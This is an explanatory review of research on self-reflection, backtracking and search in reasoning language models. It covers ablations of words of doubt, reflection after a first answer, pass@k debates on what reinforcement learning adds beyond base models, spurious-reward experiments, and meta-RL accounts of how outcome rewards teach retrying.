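The strongest evidence that written doubt does some work comes from removing it. Kim, Luo and colleagues told each of five models to proceed without expressing uncertainty, collected 800 problems that the model still got right, and fine-tuned it on those responses. All the training examples were therefore correct, and the model had written them itself. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell in every case:

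| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Drop in problems solved (of 30) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 80.0% | 43.3% | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 50.0% | 30.0% | 6 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 16.7% | 10.0% | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.7% | 3.3% | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.3% | 6.7% | 2 |

A drop of two problems could easily be chance. The two DeepSeek models are distilled, meaning they learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's text.

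The drop in the 32-billion-parameter model is too big to dismiss, but the fine-tuning may have removed more than doubt. A model told to proceed directly probably also writes less and checks less, and the problems it still solves are likely the easier ones. The table compares each model with its original version, not with a version fine-tuned on 800 of its own responses with the doubt left in. Fine-tuning on so few examples can do harm by itself, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing doubt. When the researchers trained various models on 800 responses full of doubt, in which "wait" appeared 77 times on average, some improved by up to 2.6 times and others got substantially worse.

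A second experiment added doubt to the models' written reasoning instead of removing it. The researchers took failed attempts by two base models, cut each one off partway, and let the model continue, sometimes after inserting a remark such as "Wait, is that correct?" The remark didn't identify a mistake or even confirm that there was one. With the remark, about 15% of the failed attempts reached the right answer. Some attempts also succeeded without it, since the cut sometimes came before the mistake, but this almost never happened when 90% of the attempt was already written, whereas the remark still helped at that point. Because the experiment used only failed attempts, it can't show how often the same remark would lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

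### Banning the words

An intervention that leaves the model's weights unchanged seems to give the opposite result. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) blocked models from producing words such as "wait", "hmm", "alternatively" and "check". On the 2025 AIME, QwQ-32B's accuracy rose from 66.7% to 68.0% with 31% fewer tokens, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 66.7% to 64.4% with 14% fewer. These changes in accuracy are small for a 30-problem test, even averaged over five runs.

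Models still search when words of doubt are blocked. In one example that Wang and colleagues examined, Qwen3-32B still threw out a false root and checked its solution in both original equations, but it dropped several repeated derivations of the same algebra. Kim, Luo and colleagues also tried blocking words of doubt, and saw models switch to other ways of expressing it, so they turned to fine-tuning. The two kinds of study test different things, because fine-tuning can remove the habit of checking, while a ban mostly removes the words that announce a check.

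This doesn't explain everything, because the ban in Kim, Luo and colleagues' experiment lowered performance by around 10%. Their models were distilled ones, and Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in distilled models. With the words blocked, the smaller Qwen3 models, which had learned by distillation, lost more than 12 points on the 2025 AIME. Wang and colleagues suggest that these models rely on the form of the reasoning they copied. Their distilled models were also smaller than the one trained by reinforcement learning, so size could have been the cause, but one of the models in the other study had 32 billion parameters and its performance fell too. The two results are compatible if models trained directly by reinforcement learning depend less on particular words. (Penalizing words of doubt during GRPO is a different test again, since the model can adapt to the penalty.)

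### Checking after the first answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, asked how often reflection changes the answer. They collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. Another model marked each place where a response stated a candidate answer, and human checkers accepted 94% of the marks in a sample. The researchers treated everything after the first candidate as reflection.

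More than 90% of the reflections that followed a model's first answer left that answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Reinforcement learning didn't seem to make reflection much more useful. In one 7-billion-parameter model, it raised the accuracy of the first answer by 7.7 points and the accuracy gained from later reflection by 0.1 points.

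Even so, removing the checks reduces accuracy. Kang and colleagues built a system that stopped Qwen3-8B after one or three candidate answers, depending on the question. It saved 24.5% of the tokens but lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 81.8%, which means about 19% more wrong answers.

The larger problem is that the method counts reflection only after the model proposes its first answer. In the earlier attempt at making 32, the model goes wrong and recovers before it proposes 8 × 4 = 32. Kang and colleagues' method would probably record a correct first answer and no reflection, even though the response is a clear example of search.

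Lee and colleagues studied what reasoning models do before giving their first answer. In three models, including DeepSeek-R1, they found an average of 19.1 checks on intermediate steps per response, compared with 6.1 checks on a final answer. When a check on an intermediate step led the model to contradict an earlier step outright, Gemini 3 Flash rated 64% of the original steps and 84% of the replacements as correct. The replacements were also more likely to support a correct final answer (20% against 5%). This largely reconciles the results, because models can repair steps before reaching an answer even if they rarely overturn it afterwards.

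One of Kang and colleagues' experiments is some evidence against the idea that training improves first answers by improving the search before them. They fine-tuned two models on correct responses cut off after the first, second, and so on up to the sixth candidate answer, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Going from one candidate to six raised accuracy by about four points. Nearly all of the gain was in the first answer, perhaps because the extra rechecks exposed the models to several ways of solving each problem. Yet the models didn't spend more tokens before that answer. This was learning by imitation, though, and reinforcement learning could work differently.

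The starting point also explains why two studies disagree about difficulty. Kang and colleagues find more reflection on easy problems, while Kim, Lai and colleagues find that DeepSeek-R1's conversational behaviours are more common on hard ones. The first answer to an easy problem comes early and leaves plenty of room for rechecking, but much of the questioning on a hard problem happens before there is any answer to recheck.

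Reconsidering an answer also helps more on some tasks, such as rebus puzzles, where the obvious reading is often wrong. Guo and colleagues tested eleven recent models on 400 of these puzzles and compared the first and last answers within each response. The last answers were more accurate for every model, by 0.6 to 11.4 points. Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 23% of its wrong first answers and replaced 6% of its right ones with wrong ones, a net gain of 8.4 points. GPT-5.6 Sol gained the most, but its visible reasoning averaged only about 105 characters per puzzle and is probably a summary, so its real first answers may have been different.

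### Steps that don't affect the answer

Another way to test a step is to tamper with it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, slightly changed the numbers in one step of a response, stopped the model there, and measured how much less (or more) likely it was to give its original final answer. They did this twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The first version tests whether the model needs the step, and the second whether the step can lead to the answer without reliable support. The step's score is the average size of the two effects:

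TTS = ½(|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

Zhao and colleagues' True-Thinking Score (TTS) measures how much a reasoning step shifts the probability of the answer, on average. They call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less, which is a shift of at most half a percentage point. On MATH, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6 were decorative, as were nearly 60% of those written by the smaller Qwen3.6-35B. Some of these decorative steps were checks. In one example, when the researchers had altered the earlier numbers, the model ignored a correct check it had written and gave a wrong answer.

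A low score is a good reason not to treat a step as a record of how the model reached its answer, but it's a poorer measure of whether the step was worth writing. Once a model abandons an approach that fails, it no longer needs the numbers from that attempt. Changing them may have no effect on the answer, even though the attempt ruled something out. *ReasoningFlow* suggests that reasoning models write a lot of this kind of text. In their responses, 79.6% of the wrong steps never fed into a final answer, and only 14.4% led to a wrong answer.

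The same caution applies to pruning. Zhao and colleagues deleted half the steps in finished responses by Nemotron3-Super-120B, starting with the lowest-scoring, and had the model answer from what remained. Accuracy barely changed, whereas deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered it. This doesn't show that the deleted text was unnecessary, because the remaining steps already contained the successful line of reasoning, and the model may have needed to write the rest to find it.

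In another experiment, which comes closer to this, they trained a smaller model, Nemotron3-Nano-30B, on 300 of its own pruned responses. Its accuracy on new MATH problems stayed at 88%, while its average response shrank from 732 tokens to 488. So this model could omit about a third of its text without losing accuracy, at least on problems that it mostly solved in under a thousand tokens. The result may not carry over to R1-Zero's longest attempts, which could be more than 60 times that length.

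### Why changes of approach go with wrong answers

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro make the strongest case against mid-response changes of approach. They trained small Qwen and Llama models with GRPO and collected over a million responses at different stages of training. About 6% contained a shift in strategy. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, responses with a shift were right 2.6% of the time, and those without one 16.4%.

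Most of that gap comes from pooling three different tasks. More than 80% of the shifts occurred on Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle that this model almost never solved, with or without a shift. On mathematics alone, 14% of responses with a shift were correct, compared with 33% of those without. Comparing responses to the same problem reduces the difference to about eight percentage points. On cryptic crosswords, responses with a shift were correct more often, though that difference could be due to chance after controlling for the clue.

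The remaining eight points still don't show that changing approach does harm. A model is more likely to change approach when an attempt is going badly, so these attempts would have failed more often anyway. Only an intervention can separate the two explanations, and the one they ran favors reconsidering. When they added an instruction to reconsider and think step by step and ran the models again, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. About 51,000 responses went from wrong to right, and 23,500 went from right to wrong. The extra text may have helped as much as the reconsidering did, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that reconsidering is useless.

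They also found that shifts became neither more common nor more helpful during training. This is weak evidence about long runs, because their longest run lasted 1,000 steps and raised the model's mathematics accuracy from 31% to 35%. R1-Zero, which was trained in a much larger run, also hardly ever wrote "wait" at step 1,000.

When a model questions its work with no visible error to prompt it, the doubt is usually misplaced. Kim, Luo and colleagues found that, on average, only 24% of these spontaneous doubts fell on reasoning that had gone wrong. Base models almost never corrected themselves in this way. The researchers argue that such doubt is still worth having, because an attempt can drift off course without producing a contradiction, and then nothing else will trigger a check. Their argument holds only if a false alarm does little harm. This is often true, because the model rechecks a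 correct step and confirms it.

Sometimes a model reaches the right answer and keeps searching. Marjanović and colleagues print part of a response in which DeepSeek-R1 counts the ways to seat eight people at a round table with three friends together. It treats the friends as a block and gets 720, which is right. It then fixes one friend's seat and gets 240, because it counts only the arrangements with that friend in the middle of the three. It alternates between the methods, and by the twentieth round it has a third answer, 480. The researchers call this repeated return to old ideas rumination. They also find that each problem has a best range of reasoning lengths, beyond which DeepSeek-R1's accuracy falls.

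Choosing between candidates is therefore a separate skill from finding them, and current models still have trouble with it. Guo and colleagues recorded every point in a rebus response at which the model reached a better position, such as the right answer or a clue it had overlooked. The models failed to keep between 8% and 60% of these improvements, depending on the model. Of the responses in which the model identified a conflict between its answer and the clues, between a third and two-thirds contained no effective revision afterwards.

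## Were these habits already in the base model?

Reinforcement learning changes the probability of text that the model itself writes. If a base model never wrote anything like backtracking, training would have no successful examples of it to reinforce. So R1-Zero's base model must have shown at least traces of these habits before reinforcement learning. Several studies have found the habits in base models, though some models show them far more than others.

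### The Qwen and Llama experiment

Gandhi and colleagues trained two base models of about the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown with an identical setup of 250 PPO steps and four attempts per puzzle. Both started with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and its accuracy began to climb. Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

To find out why, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini look for four behaviours in the models' responses: verification, backtracking, subgoal setting (aiming for a useful intermediate result) and backward chaining (working back from the target, as in "To reach 75, we need a number divisible by..."). Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama did. It also showed them more often than Llama-3.1-70B, which rarely backtracked despite being more than 20 times Qwen's size.

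Two models can differ in many ways, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the behaviours caused the gain. The researchers therefore changed Llama's behaviour by priming it, or briefly fine-tuning it on example traces, before reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the traces, which contained backtracking alone, backtracking with one of the other behaviours, or all four. After priming, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen's results, whereas placeholder text hadn't helped it.

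In the most informative version of the experiment, Llama was primed only with traces that ended in a wrong answer. It improved just as much as it did after priming with correct ones, so it can't have been relying on correct solutions from Claude. Llama learned a way of attempting the puzzle from the traces, and the reward then reinforced the attempts that worked.

In the model primed with all four behaviours, reinforcement learning also made backtracking and verification more common, while subgoal setting and backward chaining declined. Either of those two persisted if the model had been primed with only that behaviour and backtracking. Priming could also do harm, since Qwen stopped exploring its original behaviours after it was fine-tuned on empty chains of thought.

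This is good evidence that a model's starting habits affect what it learns, but it doesn't show that Llama needed priming. R1-Zero hardly ever wrote "wait" in its first 4,000 steps, so 250 steps may have been too few for Llama to develop the habits by itself. Every set of behavioural traces also included backtracking, so the experiment can't show whether verification without backtracking would have been enough.

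Gandhi and colleagues also tested whether more ordinary text could have the same effect as Countdown traces written for the purpose. They sampled 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web pages and found that verification and backtracking were infrequent. They then built one training set from documents that contained the four behaviours and another from documents with little sign of them. Qwen-2.5-32B rewrote both sets in the same format of questions, thoughts and answers. Each set contained 8.3 million tokens, which is small by pretraining standards. Llama learned Countdown about as well as Qwen after training on the first set, but improved little after training on the second.

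The Kimi Team also primed their model before reinforcement learning. *Kimi k1.5* describes fine-tuning it on a small set of long reasoning traces, which the team produced by prompting and checked for correctness. They designed the set to show planning, evaluation of intermediate steps, reflection and exploration of alternatives. Because the model had seen trial and error before it received any reward, its search didn't arise from reward alone, and its success only weakly supports the team's hypothesis that a final-answer reward teaches trial and error.

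### Reflection before reinforcement learning

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base without priming it first. Liu and colleagues gave the base model 500 MATH questions with R1-Zero's template and found a fair number of self-reflections in its responses. In one response about the first 15 rows of Pascal's triangle, it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" and then gave a correct formula for the number of entries. Nearly all the other base models they tested produced self-reflections too.

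They counted a response as reflective only if both a list of phrases and GPT-4o-mini detected reflection, which is a fairly strict test. They were more lenient about frequency, counting a question if any one of eight responses contained reflection, so the results show that the habit existed but not that it was common. R1-Zero reflected more often than the base model, and its correct responses were about eight times as long. But for nearly half the questions they examined, R1-Zero's reflective responses were no more accurate than its others.

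The phrases also differed between model families. Llama models often wrote "think again", while Qwen2.5 models tended to use phrases such as "double-check" and "re-evaluate". Liu and colleagues attribute this to differences in pretraining data, which would fit Gandhi and colleagues' results.

Reflection can appear very early in pretraining. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), by the company Essential AI, tests 40 versions of the open OLMo-2 models, saved at different points in pretraining. The researchers took correct chains of thought, planted small errors that led to a wrong answer, added the word "Wait," and let the model continue. With six sets of problems, there were 240 combinations of model version and problem set, and in 231 of them the model reached the right answer at least once. Accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in pretraining, and the correlation between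 accuracy and the logarithm of computation averaged 0.76.

"At least once" is an easy standard to meet when some of the sets contain thousands of problems. The researchers also counted every correct answer as reflection, even if the model never mentioned an error. Still, acknowledging the error in writing seems to have helped. On one set of grade-school problems, when models responded to "Wait," by acknowledging a mistake, they did about as well as when the prompt told them there was one. Otherwise, they did about as well as with no prompt.

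The models were worse at fixing their own mistakes. In 154 of the 240 combinations, they corrected at least one, although the researchers had kept only problems that every version of a given size got wrong. With more pretraining, the models acknowledged their mistakes more often on all six sets, but their success in fixing them improved less consistently.

Essential AI's researchers usually supplied the "Wait," themselves, so their main results show whether a model can recover from a mistake when prompted. A base model may have that ability but rarely use it. Reinforcement learning could still be what makes the model stop and check without a prompt.

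### The dispute over pass@k

If base models can already reflect, perhaps reinforcement learning just makes them solve more reliably what they could already solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the best-known case for this view. They used a measure called pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its expected pass@*k* on that problem is

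pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. Its pass@1, or ordinary accuracy, has risen from 2% to 45%, but its pass@256 has fallen from 99% to 50% because it now never solves the second problem.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but their base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained counterpart by about nine points at 128 attempts. As one training run progressed, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. All six algorithms they compared, including PPO and GRPO, gave similar results.

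With so many attempts, a model can get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses would probably include the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on AIME problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. Excluding one ambiguous case, they found at least one sound solution to five of the six problems. Some of the base model's correct solutions to the hardest problems were long and reflective.

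They also tested whether the base model could plausibly have written the trained model's responses. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives a high average probability to the tokens of a text. The trained model's responses had low perplexity under the base model, similar to the base model's own most typical responses. This test used only two problems. Distillation gave a different result, since a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's text outperformed its base model at every number of attempts they tried.

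Yue and colleagues' results are strong evidence that the training runs they studied mostly redistributed probability among solutions the base models could already find, but weaker evidence about what reinforcement learning can do in general. One reply is that the runs were too short, and *ProRL*, a 2025 paper from NVIDIA, argues that prolonged training does expand what a model can solve. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained for longer could eventually overtake the base model. In their run, though, more training lowered pass@256, so a longer run would probably also need a way to keep the model's attempts varied.

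*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the limit partly to the model getting no signal from questions it always fails, and argues that a curriculum can overcome this. It tests whether the trained model solves problems that the base model fails even with the same large number of attempts.

### Building new skills from old ones

A different reply is that training can combine old skills into new ones. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model invented functions that transform strings of text. Reinforcement learning then enabled it to apply one function to the output of another, in combinations it hadn't seen. It also learned to chain more functions than it had practised with. Training on the same data by predicting the next token had neither effect. Because the functions were invented, the model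 couldn't have memorized the answers in pretraining.

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) reports a similar result in Countdown. It represents each solution as a tree of operations and tracks which tree shapes the model could produce. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve puzzles with more numbers than it had trained on, using tree shapes that were new to it. It learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and remained unreliable on some of the lopsided ones.

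Other experiments found limits. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills produced large gains on each, but models almost always failed when a problem required combining them. *Select and Improve* (2026) chained several algebra problems so that each answer fed into the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems worked well if the model had first seen examples of two-problem chains. Without those examples, it produced no improvement, even though the model could solve the individual problems.

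The differences in set-up probably explain some of the disagreement. *OMEGA* excludes combined problems from training, so the model gets no reward for combining skills. Yuan and colleagues' model seems to have practised on short combinations. In *Select and Improve*, a model that hadn't seen any combinations may almost never have completed a chain of three, and so had almost no successes to learn from. This fits the advice in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) to train on combined tasks, which also improved the individual skills. If this is right, reinforcement learning can extend a way of combining skills once the model sometimes succeeds with it, but has trouble producing the first successes.

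Better reliability is also hard to distinguish from new ability in long problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on solvable sub-tasks can build reasoning paths that the base model lacked. Suppose a problem has 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It would solve the problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 90%, it will solve the problem 12% of the time. Any practical pass@*k* test would record this as a new ability, even though each step has only become more reliable.

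### A few tokens in every hundred

The dispute was still open in October 2026, but Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) made it more precise in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and compared the trained model with the original on 120 AIME problems. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 19.3%, and the trained model wrote "Wait" an average of 5.7 times per response, up from 0.3.

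They then ran the two models side by side. Wherever both had the same most likely next token, the base model continued as usual, sampling from its own probabilities. Where they differed, the researchers inserted the trained model's choice. This happened at about 4% of tokens. They also tried giving the base model less help:

| What the base model receives | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| No help | 10.0% |
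| The trained model's usual first word, "Alright" | 13.2% |
| "Alright", plus its own most likely token wherever the models disagree | 14.7% |
| The trained model's token wherever they disagree | 18.4% |
| (The trained model alone) | 19.3% |

When the trained model supplied 4% of the tokens and the base model wrote the rest, the base model recovered about 90% of the gain, and its responses became nearly twice as long. It could evidently carry out most of the reasoning but needed help with a few choices. Simple rules for inserting reflective words didn't produce the same benefit, so those choices involved more than a habit of writing "Wait".

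This also exposes a weakness in the perplexity test. A response can have low perplexity under the base model even if the base model would practically never write it. Suppose the trained model's choice at 4% of positions has a 10% chance under the base model, instead of being nearly certain. That would raise the response's perplexity by only about 10%, but a 6,000-token response would contain 240 such choices, and the base model would almost never make all of them.

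The results also count against the idea that training simply makes a model's most probable responses even more likely. Zhang and colleagues did this directly with a sampling method that strongly favors responses already probable under the base model. It helped a little on MATH-500 but not consistently on AIME. The weak results may be partly due to the sampling method, since more responses ended without an answer.

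But they also found support for Yue and colleagues' concern about lost variety. With 256 attempts per problem, the combined models solved 67.5%, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. Both methods had the same number of attempts but not the same amount of computation, because the combined method runs both models at every token.

### Why random rewards sometimes worked

If training mostly brings out existing habits, it might not always need an accurate reward. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested an extreme case of this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and deliberately useless rewards. In one version, each response had a 50% chance of a reward regardless of its answer. In another, only responses that matched a chosen wrong answer got the reward.

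| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Correct answer | +29.1 |
| Chosen wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Random | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | +13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from the useless rewards or got worse. Shao and colleagues traced much of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of reasoning by writing Python code that it can't run. Its responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without code. Training raised the share with code from 65% to over 90%, even when the reward was random.

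Training with random rewards can strengthen habits that are already common in a model, and the 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes this to GRPO's clipping. Without clipping, the updates should cancel out on average, because the reward is unrelated to the text. With a clipping limit of 20%, GRPO stops raising a token's probability once it has gone from 10% to 12%. A token that starts at 90% can't rise by 20%, so clipping only limits how far its probability can fall.

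*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the clipping bias is too small to account for the gains, according to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026). It suggests instead that random rewards do less damage to a strong model because it gives fewer wrong responses for them to reinforce.

Some of the gain may come from memorization rather than reasoning. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen the test questions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. In Shao and colleagues' own tests on the 2025 AIME, whose questions are newer than the models, the useless rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, which is consistent with memorization. *Spurious Rewards Paradox*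 (2026) also finds signs of memorized answers in Qwen3-8B, though weaker ones, and none in the Llama and OLMo models it tests.

The starting score may also be part of the explanation. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu include *Spurious Rewards* in a list of papers whose baseline scores they dispute. Liu and colleagues had found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with its usual prompt template and 69.0% with no template. Removing the template therefore raised the score almost as much as training on random rewards did.

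But memorization and prompting don't explain everything. Mao, Yu and colleagues (*Probe with Participation Trophies*, October 2026) trained versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different stages of its development and tested them on synthetic grade-school problems. Early in pretraining, even correct rewards barely helped. Later, correct rewards worked but random ones did little. Random rewards produced large gains only once the model had entered mid-training, a later stage with more carefully selected data.

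In one experiment, Mao and colleagues trained two versions of the model on identical responses with identical random rewards. When the responses came from the later version, that version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9, so the difference must come from the model being trained. In another experiment, they replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem. The best of 32 runs raised accuracy from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run went above 23%. Most random-reward runs gained far less than the best ones. But no run could have learned a correct answer from its reward, so the model must already have had the ability.

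Mao and colleagues' results also complicate the earlier finding that OLMo models don't benefit from random rewards. Their experiments used easier problems and many more runs, and a few lucky runs can greatly affect the results.

### What "emergent" can still mean

R1-Zero's base model already reflected, and smaller base models recovered from mistakes early in pretraining, so reinforcement learning did not create checking and backtracking from nothing. R1-Zero's search is still emergent in a weaker sense, because these habits became much more common even though nobody rewarded them directly or showed the model examples of them after pretraining.

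A base model that occasionally writes "wait" won't necessarily stop at the right time, check the right things or keep a long search on track. Zhang and colleagues' experiment suggests that much of the gain from training comes from better choices of this kind. If skills combine as they did in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, a model could also learn long searches that its base model would practically never complete, even though the base model could already make each move in them.

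## How can one reward at the end teach a model to check and retry?

When only the final answer is rewarded, an abandoned approach gets no reward of its own. Researchers had studied a similar problem years earlier in meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to work out unfamiliar tasks quickly instead of mastering one task. They rewarded a whole series of tries together, so that an early try can be rewarded for making a later one better.

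### Rewarding a series of tries

Suppose one of ten boxes contains a prize, and an agent gets two tries with the prize in the same box each time. On each try it can open a box or read a label that names the right one. Reading the label earns nothing on that try, so an agent trained to maximize each try's reward would never do it. Over both tries, though, reading the label and then opening the right box earns one prize. Opening a box each time earns 0.3 prizes on average, with 0.1 from the first try and 0.2 from the second, when the agent can reopen a winning box or rule out an empty one.

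Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, trained a network to maximize this kind of total, the reward from a whole series of tries at a task. The network carried a memory from one try to the next and received its past actions and rewards as inputs. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm slowly adjusted its weights. After training, the weights stayed fixed, and the network adapted to each new task using only its memory. In one experiment, it had two tries at finding a target in a maze it hadn't seen before. Successful first tries took 52.4 steps on average, and successful second tries took 39.1. The network had learned to remember what it found without being rewarded for exploring, though it sometimes forgot and searched the maze again.

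The early tries in this set-up still earn rewards of their own, which can lead an agent to stop exploring too soon. Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, saw this in a grid world whose rules changed from task to task. The agent trained with RL² kept finding a single goal square and then did not explore further. Their variant, E-RL², sets the rewards from designated exploratory tries to zero when it calculates the training update, though the network still receives those rewards as inputs. An exploratory try can then earn credit only through the rewards of later tries. E-RL² had the best final score in the grid world. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that this method gives the agent fewer rewards to learn from.

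### The same idea within one chain of thought

Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, treat a chain of thought as a series of tries. The question is the unfamiliar task, each stretch of reasoning is a try, and the text so far is the memory. A reward for the final answer then works much like E-RL². The only drawback of a failed approach is the space it takes up, and the approach gains credit if it makes the final answer more likely to be right. This argument depends on when the reward arrives and doesn't require every token to get the same credit.

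The maze agent got a reward when it reached the target, so the reward showed which route had worked. A language model, however, gets no reward until it has finished writing, so it has to judge for itself along the way whether an attempt has succeeded.

Rewarding only the outcome also doesn't guarantee that each try is useful. Qu and colleagues cut off the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B after different numbers of tries, treating words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" as boundaries between tries, and made it answer immediately. On harder questions, with the same amount of computation, a majority vote over answers from much shorter chains often worked better than letting one chain continue. However, this model had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so the result is weak evidence of what an outcome reward teaches directly.

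### When another try is worth taking

In *e3*, Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that a model learns to search only if it is better at some skills than at others. Their main example is the verification-generation gap, where the model is better at recognizing a correct answer than at producing one. Countdown has a large gap because checking that 8 × 4 = 32 takes one multiplication, while finding 8 × 4 may take many attempts. Multiplying two five-digit numbers has a small gap because the obvious way to check the result is to multiply them again.

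They illustrate the benefit with what they call the *pᵏ* model. Suppose each try fails with probability *p*, tries are independent, and the model always knows whether its answer is right. It stops as soon as it succeeds and gives up after *k* tries. It fails overall only if every try fails, so its success rate is

1 − *p*ᵏ

If each try fails 70% of the time, the model succeeds 30% of the time with one try and 76% with four. To do as well with a single try, it would have to cut its failure rate to 24%. Training can therefore improve the model by making each try better or by making the model try more times.

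The second way depends on the quality of the checks. The table extends the example to a model whose checks accept 90% of right answers and reject 90% of wrong ones, and to another whose checks are coin flips. On its last try, each model submits whatever answer it has.

| Tries allowed | Perfect checks | 90% accurate checks | Coin-flip checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 47% | 30% |
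| 4 | 76% | 65% | 30% |
| 8 | 94% | 77% | 30% |
| No limit | 100% | 79% | 30% |

If the model's checks are 90% accurate, extra tries soon stop helping much, because the model eventually accepts a wrong answer. Extra tries don't help at all when its checks are no better than a coin flip.

This also explains why a reward for the final answer can teach a model to retry. Suppose the model has reached an answer and has correctly found it to be wrong in a check. If it stops there, it will get no reward, whereas another try has a 30% chance of earning one. Training therefore makes another try more likely at that point. If the checks are coin flips, an answer that fails one is still 30% likely to be right, the same as a new answer. Retrying is then no better than stopping, so training does not favor it.

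Real attempts aren't independent, which can help or hurt. In Countdown, Setlur and colleagues found that each new attempt depended more on the earlier ones as training went on, and that the model learned not to repeat the attempt it had just made. But it could still waste many attempts. In one example, the model had to make 466 from 14, 37, 56, 61 and 65, and it took 24 numbered attempts to find 37 × 14 − 56 + 65 − 61. In seven of them, it simply added all five numbers and got 233. The checks were easy and nearly all correct, so the model never accepted a wrong answer.

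### Testing the gap

Setlur and colleagues compared three cases, all using versions of Llama-3.2-3B. The first was Countdown, starting from a model that Gandhi and colleagues had fine-tuned for their study of search habits. The second was multiplication of five-digit numbers, where the model rarely checked its work. The third was the same multiplication task, but with a model that had been fine-tuned on another model's worked solutions and checked intermediate steps, such as the product of one number and a single digit of the other.

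In Countdown, responses got longer during reinforcement learning, and accuracy rose as the researchers raised the training length limit from 512 to 2,048 tokens. Models trained with limits of 512 or 1,024 tokens kept improving when given 8 to 16 times as many tokens at test time. In ordinary multiplication, raising the training limit from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens helped, but raising it again did not. Response length fluctuated without approaching the limit, and allowing 16 times as many tokens at test time improved accuracy by no more than 2%. After the fine-tuning on checked solutions, the multiplication results were more like those for Countdown, with longer responses and clear gains in accuracy from extra tokens at test time.

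Comparing the two multiplication runs gives the best evidence that checking matters, because the task is the same in both. But the fine-tuning also showed the model many correct multiplications that a stronger model had carefully laid out. A fairer comparison would use a model fine-tuned on the same solutions with the checks removed. The Countdown model had also already learned to backtrack and verify, so these experiments show how reinforcement learning amplifies search but don't show how search first appears.

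### What failed attempts contribute

When a model gives a wrong answer and stops, it ends the response with an end token. GRPO gives the failed attempt a negative advantage, so training makes that token less likely after that text. Next-token probabilities must add up to 1, so other tokens become more likely. If the model already sometimes writes "Wait" at such points, "Wait" can gain some of that probability. Setlur and colleagues argue that this is how failed attempts lead to longer responses with more checks. Some of the longer responses then succeed, and training reinforces them.

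To test this, they compared ordinary GRPO with a version that ignores every response with a negative advantage and learns only from the successful ones. They trained both on Countdown puzzles with five numbers. With successes only, the number of attempts per response and the response length stopped growing, and accuracy fell. The model's choice of next token also became much less varied. On mathematics problems, models trained this way more often repeated the same text when allowed to write longer responses.

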